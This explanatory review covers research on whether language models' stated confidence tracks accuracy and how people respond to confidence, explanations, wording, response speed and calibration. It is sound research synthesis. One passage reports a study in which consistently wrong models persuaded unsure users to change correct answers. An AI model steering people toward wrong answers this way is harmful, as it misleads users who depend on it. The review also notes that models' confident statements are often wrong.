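A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn to recognise its mistakes, or it might only learn to measure how strongly it favors one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish the two with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability a model gives to the right option, and consistency as

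consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / ln(number of options).

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model picks a wrong option with probability 0.97 and each of the other three, including the right one, with probability 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

Before fine-tuning, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). The researchers then fine-tuned each model together with a linear probe, which estimates confidence from the model's final internal state before it answers. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of fine-tuning. The first figure comes from written numbers and the second from a probe, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

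The trained confidence followed consistency more closely on medical questions and accuracy more closely on arithmetic. On medical specialties left out of training, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was often far too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency instead of accuracy when they were tested on science or medicine.

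Yax and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the model's confidence matched its consistency. This match appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the match with accuracy appeared later and only near the training data. They interpret this to mean that a model can learn how well it does on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could from its test results, but on unfamiliar ones it can only detect how firmly it favors an answer.

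If this holds more widely, training a model to state its confidence will not solve the problem of repeated errors. A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would have high confidence because its answers are consistent, unless its training had included similar questions. The experiment did not include written reasoning or free-text answers, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. Reasoning before stating confidence might reveal a contradiction that a probe of the model's state before answering would miss.

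## How people respond to a model's confidence

People tend to rely more on a model's answer when its confidence is high, whether that confidence is shown as a number or expressed in the wording. In most experiments, relying on confidence this way didn't improve their decisions, often because they had no better answer of their own when the model's confidence was low. When nothing indicates the model's confidence, people tend to overestimate how often the model is right.

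### What people infer from an explanation

Chat models usually give an answer and an explanation without a probability, so users have to judge from the text whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities but didn't show it to the participants.

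The first two rows of the table compare the models' confidence with people's estimates. The third row comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Source of the estimate | GPT-3.5: ECE | AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4o: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 10.4% | 0.751 | 15.4% | 0.746 | 14.1% | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 26.4% | 0.589 | 29.1% | 0.602 | 16.5% | 0.593 |
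| People, wording matched to confidence | 15.0% | 0.694 | 22.5% | 0.652 | 11.1% | 0.689 |

The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people's estimates did so only slightly better than chance. When people misjudged the models' accuracy on the exam questions, they usually overestimated it.

Part of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions from every level of model confidence, which made the set harder than the full collection. GPT-3.5 answered 55 percent of the chosen questions correctly, compared with 63 percent of the full collection, so even someone who knew its usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

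### Wording and length

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in nine styles. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models.

People also thought an answer more likely to be right when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and least likely when it came with none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

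Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept people's estimates for "not sure" explanations only when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, for "somewhat sure" explanations only when it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and for "sure" explanations only when it was above 0.75. This improved calibration and discrimination for all three models (last row of the table).

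The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same estimates. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.3 percent and the AUROC was 0.649, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. On the other hand, the participants saw wording unrelated to the model's confidence, and they might have learned to pay more attention to the wording if it had been reliable.

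The wording used to express uncertainty also affects how people respond. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

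In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that people relied heavily on a model's responses whether or not the model marked them as certain. The models seldom expressed uncertainty unless asked to. When they were asked to express confidence, an average of 47 percent of their confident responses were wrong. The researchers also found that the human preferences developers use in chat training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training on such preferences would teach models to leave out the phrases that helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

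In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on it more, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

### Response speed and the label "AI"

People also infer confidence from how fast an answer comes and from who they think gave it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. Software generated both sets of choices from the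 same data, so the two were equally accurate and fast.

Each additional second before a choice lowered the rating by about 10 points (11 for the robot and 9 for the person). Participants also thought the robot was more confident than the person overall, although both behaved the same way. The table shows the average ratings in this experiment and four later ones.

| Task | Artificial agent | Person |
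|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern: robot with humanlike speed and accuracy | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern: robot with machine-like speed and accuracy | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a pattern: "computer algorithm" | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

The difference disappeared for emotions, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at recognizing them. Another experiment supports this. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. When the two then performed equally well, participants still gave the previously more accurate one a higher confidence rating, 59 compared with 55.

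These ratings describe how confident an agent seems, which differs from how likely people think it is to be right. To see whether the label also affects decisions, Colombatto and Fleming let people change their own answer after seeing advice. When the advice differed from their answer, people changed it 30 percent of the time. The odds of changing were about four times as high when the advice was labeled as coming from a "computer algorithm" as when it was labeled as coming from a person. None of the experiments used a chat model, and the tasks were much simpler than most questions people ask one.

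A chatbot's slow answer can make a better impression than a fast one. According to ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026), researchers at New York University gave 240 people a chatbot that responded after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The people who waited longer thought its responses were more carefully considered, although they all came from the same model. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports that the delay didn't change how people used the chatbot.

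The two findings are compatible, since a speaker who pauses can seem both thoughtful and unsure. Speed is a reasonable clue to a person's confidence, but a chatbot's speed also depends on the length of its response and on how busy the servers are.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether showing people a model's confidence as a number helps them decide. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, education and occupation. Each participant made 40 predictions, earning 5 cents for each right one and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. After each prediction, they could keep their answer or switch to the answer of a well-calibrated classifier. Half of the participants saw the classifier's confidence,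 in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

People who saw the classifier's confidence switched to its prediction much more often when the confidence was above 80 percent, and somewhat less often when it was below 60 percent. Those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to switch without seeing what the classifier had predicted. Showing the confidence therefore made people's willingness to rely on the model depend on its chance of being right, as advocates of showing it hope.

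But showing participants the classifier's confidence did not significantly change the accuracy of the decisions they made with its help. Participants alone were right 65 percent of the time, and the classifier alone was right 75 percent of the time.

The threshold rule explains why doubting a model when its confidence is low can make a user's decisions worse. When the only alternative is the user's own answer, the user should follow the model whenever it is more likely to be right. Suppose that when the model's confidence is low, it is right 55 percent of the time and the user is right 52 percent of the time on the same cases. A user who replaces the model's answers with their own in these cases will make slightly worse decisions. In the income experiment, cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the classifier at every level of confidence.

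Steyvers and colleagues found the same with language models. Participants in the exam experiments also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates of its accuracy but not their answers.

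Neither experiment included a reliable way to check answers, such as an expert to consult. The results therefore show only that a user who can do no more than replace a doubtful answer with a guess gains little from knowing that it is doubtful. Confidence may still help users decide which answers to check.

Even exaggerated confidence might help people who are less accurate than a model but don't follow it enough. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which presenting a model as more confident than it was made people's final decisions more accurate. Designing systems this way is risky, because the same exaggeration would do harm wherever the user knows better than the model. The paper also describes a study in which a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust much more than its confidence in single predictions, which had little effect.

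### Experiments from 2026

In a long response, confidence can be shown for the whole response or for parts of it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave each person responses from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. All participants had a degree but no medical job, and they could follow links or search the web before they answered. The first group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw one score for the whole response, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

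| What people saw | Agreed with the model | Accuracy | Confidence in their own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's reported confidence in the model. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the model, though a warning should reduce it. This may be because people took the unhighlighted words as confirmed. The highlighting came from token probabilities, which are a poor guide to which words are false.

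The scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on links for 32 percent of the questions, compared with 56 percent in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. Their accuracy didn't drop significantly, so more checking may not have helped much on such hard questions. One participant who reported carefully verifying the answers online and felt very sure of them got only half right.

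The quality of the scores may also have limited their value. The researchers deliberately used typical scores instead of selecting good ones, and two of the three displays relied on stated confidence, which is often too high. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

People's confidence in their own decisions can depend more on how certain a model is than on whether its advice is right. In an experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked about 200 people to rate their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, but differed by only about 0.1 between right and wrong advice. Explanations had no significant effect.

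People seem much easier to persuade when they are unsure of their answer before they see the model's. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested language models that tried to persuade people to change an answer. Even a consistently unhelpful model persuaded unsure people 61 percent of the time. When people were very confident and had received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful, it persuaded them 21 percent of the time, which was not significantly above chance. On final questions without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure people 89 percent of the time and of confident people 44 percent of the time. The unsure and confident groups took part in different experiments, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

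### When the user knows something the model doesn't

So far, the main obstacle has been that people know too little to improve on the model. Users with knowledge of their own face a different problem. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows how a calibrated probability can lead them to the wrong decision.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of 200 patients has a disease, and a doctor judges independently whether the disease is likely.

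| Doctor's judgment | Model's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.4 | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Unlikely | 0.6 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Likely | 0.4 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Likely | 0.6 | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients it gives a probability of 0.4 have the disease, as do 60 of the 100 it gives 0.6. But among the patients the doctor considers unlikely to have the disease, those given 0.6 have it less often than those given 0.4. This could happen if a harmless drug raises the blood value the model uses, and the doctor knows which patients take it.

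If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 3, the doctor should treat patients whose chance of disease is above 25 percent. Among the "unlikely" patients, that means treating those the model puts at 0.4 but not those it puts at 0.6, for a total loss of 70. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as the model's probability rises can do no better than treat all 120, for a total loss of 86. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that even a rational user is unlikely to discover the best policy in such cases.

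Their remedy is to make the model's confidence human-aligned. If h is the user's own confidence that the patient is ill and b is the model's, this requires

P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

The chance of disease must never fall when either the doctor's or the model's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. They prove that under this condition, some near-optimal policy relies more on higher confidence. Multicalibration meets the condition if the cases are grouped by the user's own level of confidence. In the example, it would replace the model's probabilities with the shares in the last column, and the doctor could then apply the 25 percent threshold to every patient.

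To test the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyzed four tasks in which people had recorded their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's advice. People followed the simple rule that the theory assumes, raising their own confidence more when the classifier's was higher, however confident they had been at first. In three of the tasks, which involved art, sarcasm and census data, the classifier's confidence was not fully human-aligned, so this rule couldn't lead to the best decisions.

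That analysis used existing data, so nobody worked with a corrected classifier. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the remedy directly, with 703 people playing an online card game with an AI model's help. People made better decisions when the model's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Applying multicalibration with respect to the players' confidence improved both the alignment and their results.

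A card game suits this method because software can record each player's confidence before showing the model's, and the outcome is soon known. But someone who asks a chat model an open question usually hasn't formed an answer yet, let alone stated a probability for it.
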